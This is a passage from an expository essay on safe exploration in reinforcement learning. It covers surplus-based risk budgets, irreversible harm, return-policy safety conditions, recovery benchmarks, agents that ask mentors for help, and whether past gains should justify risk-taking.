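A departure needs a known limit on its losses, and a record of gains doesn't provide one. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day by insuring someone against an event that would cost it 2,000. After 500 quiet days, it has a surplus of 500. If it judged the risk by its worst day so far, it would continue, and a single claim would put it about 1,500 behind. The limit has to come from another source, such as the rules of a game or the range of possible rewards. In poker, the limit has to cover the whole game, for the reason that Brown and Sandholm's coin game illustrates.

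The default also has to stay available and keep performing as well as it has in the past. Suppose a web page that averaged 0.5 for years slips to 0.4 without anyone noticing. With a 10% allowance, the company records a surplus of 0.05 for every visitor who sees the page. If it has promised its bank 0.45 per visitor, it actually falls another 0.05 behind with each of those visitors.

A default may also work well in ordinary conditions but fail where the agent needs it. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a recovery controller that took over whenever the robot left a defined safe region. For one robot, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate for another. Their method still reduced the first robot's falls in training by a factor of 43 compared with standard PPO. They aim to make falls as rare as possible instead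 of accepting some in exchange for reward, because a fall can break a real robot.

Gains and losses also have to be in the same unit. A cooling system that saves a lot of electricity still can't safely overheat the servers, so ACRL's budget covers only the quantity that the operators want to limit. The rule "risk what you've won" is unsafe because of a subtler mismatch, in which lucky winnings are used to offset expected losses.

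### Harm that no surplus can repair

The budget rule assumes that gains can make up for losses. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10, but each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. The direct route also has the higher expected total for jobs of up to 22 trips, but the safe route is better for longer jobs because destruction ends all later deliveries.

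The budget rule can handle this if the worst-case loss includes those later deliveries. Suppose the owner requires an average of 72 points over 1,000 trips. After 900 safe trips the robot has 72,000 points, so it has met the target for the whole job and can risk the direct route. If the job had no planned end, the robot could never take that risk. Even in the last 100 trips, the rule is right only if the owner cares about the points and not about the robot.

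In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. No payoff can exceed 1, so a good round can't make up for a bad one and the agent can't build a surplus. An agent that is 99% safe in each of 100 rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

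Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, limit the agent by whether it can get back instead of by what it has earned. Their example is a novice flying a model helicopter, who stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. In their formal version, someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration is safe at level $\delta$ if a single return policy exists for which

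$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T) \ge \delta.$$

The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Most exploration theory avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, as the CUCRL2 proof does.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that several simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe places isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits them. A bridge with a small chance of collapse may be acceptable to cross once but not every day. Knowing that a way home exists isn't enough either. If one of two exits leads home and the other is a trap, an agent that can't tell them apart has only an even chance of choosing correctly. Averaging over the possibilities can also be misleading. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. A planner that uses the average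 gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so it predicts that the agent will get up after a few tries, when there is actually a 50% chance that it never will.

"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" proves that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so its algorithm uses a stricter condition that is faster to check. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move, finds the best way home, and then chooses the most informative exploration that still meets the required level of safety. The penalties make it overcautious. In one small test, it treated a 20% chance of a blocked return path as 40%.

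In a simulation based on a map of part of Mars, a rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. When it had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return, the reduction was 7,680, and at 70% it was 35,975. Here a limit on risk helped exploration, whereas a limit on lost reward usually slows it. However, the 98% applies to each plan separately, and the published algorithm treats the rover's current position as home every time it replans. A rover that used the full 2% risk in 35 successive plans would have about an even chance of getting stuck.

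Their framework can also require a minimum expected reward, but as a separate constraint. A large surplus over the default doesn't guarantee that an agent can get back from its next step, and an agent may be able to explore in complete safety without any surplus.

Later work reduced the computation needed to check the return requirement. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the agent starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It enters a new state only if, with high confidence, the state is safe and a safe path leads back. The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent eventually explores everything it can safely reach. The proof assumes that similar states are similarly safe and that each move has a single, known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to moves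 with random results.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a robot can recover from its mistakes. The simulated robots learned continuously, with nobody to return them to the start after a mistake. In one task, an arm pushed an object around a table. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. In a second version, a shelf caught the object within the arm's reach. The object left the table just as often, but the arm could always recover it.

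In a navigation task, a learned shield that takes control when the estimated chance of recovery gets too low reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero with a small trap, but only from 89% to 88% with a larger one. A shield with perfect knowledge avoided every trap, but with the larger trap the robot never reached its goal. In another test, where a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table, the learned shield predicted falls almost perfectly but could not prevent them because the arm couldn't reach around to block the cube. An agent therefore has to check for a way back before it departs from the safe default.

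If destruction counts as an ordinary loss, a growing surplus can permit endless experiments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such experimenting is dangerous for agents guaranteed to learn to act optimally from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never give up on an action, because one more try might bring maximal rewards forever. It therefore keeps trying everything, including whatever could destroy it. With probability 1, it ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

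Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor who knows what to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that some help of this kind is necessary in general, since an agent that doesn't keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give conditions under which it can ask less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to earn nearly as much as its mentor. It asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The agent may need help for a long time. If two numbers describe each situation, the bound on its questions is about 100,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, and with ten numbers it is about 530,000.

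### Should past gains matter?

The budget rule bases a manager's options on past gains. This seems to conflict with economists' advice to ignore sunk costs, since no decision can change what people have already spent or gained. Suppose two managers can each try a new page that is equally likely to earn 30 more than the old page or 20 less. One is 25 ahead of what the old page would have earned so far, and the other is 5 ahead. The rule allows only the first manager to try the new page, although both would gain 5 on average.

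If the managers only want the highest average revenue, the objection is correct and both should try the new page. But if each company owes its bank everything the old page would have earned, a loss would leave the first company 5 above what it owes and the second 15 below. In that case, their past gains are relevant to the decision.

A surplus lets an agent absorb a loss, but it isn't a reason to gamble. If the new page lost money on average and taught the company nothing, the first manager should reject it however large the surplus. The rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because it would let an agent make a bad bet that lost everything it had gained, as long as the total stayed above the benchmark.

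Past gains can also be evidence that an option is good, but this can't justify the rule by itself, because Conservative UCB lets profits from one page cover any losses from trying a different page that no visitor has seen.

The case for the rule therefore depends on a reason to protect the total counted from a particular date. If a company starts new accounts every January, a manager with a surplus could try the page on 31 December but not on 1 January, although the page's prospects are the same on both days. A loan that runs for the calendar year would justify treating the two days differently, but keeping annual accounts out of habit is not enough reason to do so.

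When nobody needs to protect a total, it makes more sense to limit each departure separately. Ge and colleagues do this with adaptation safety, and Khezeli and Bitar do it with a limit on every round.
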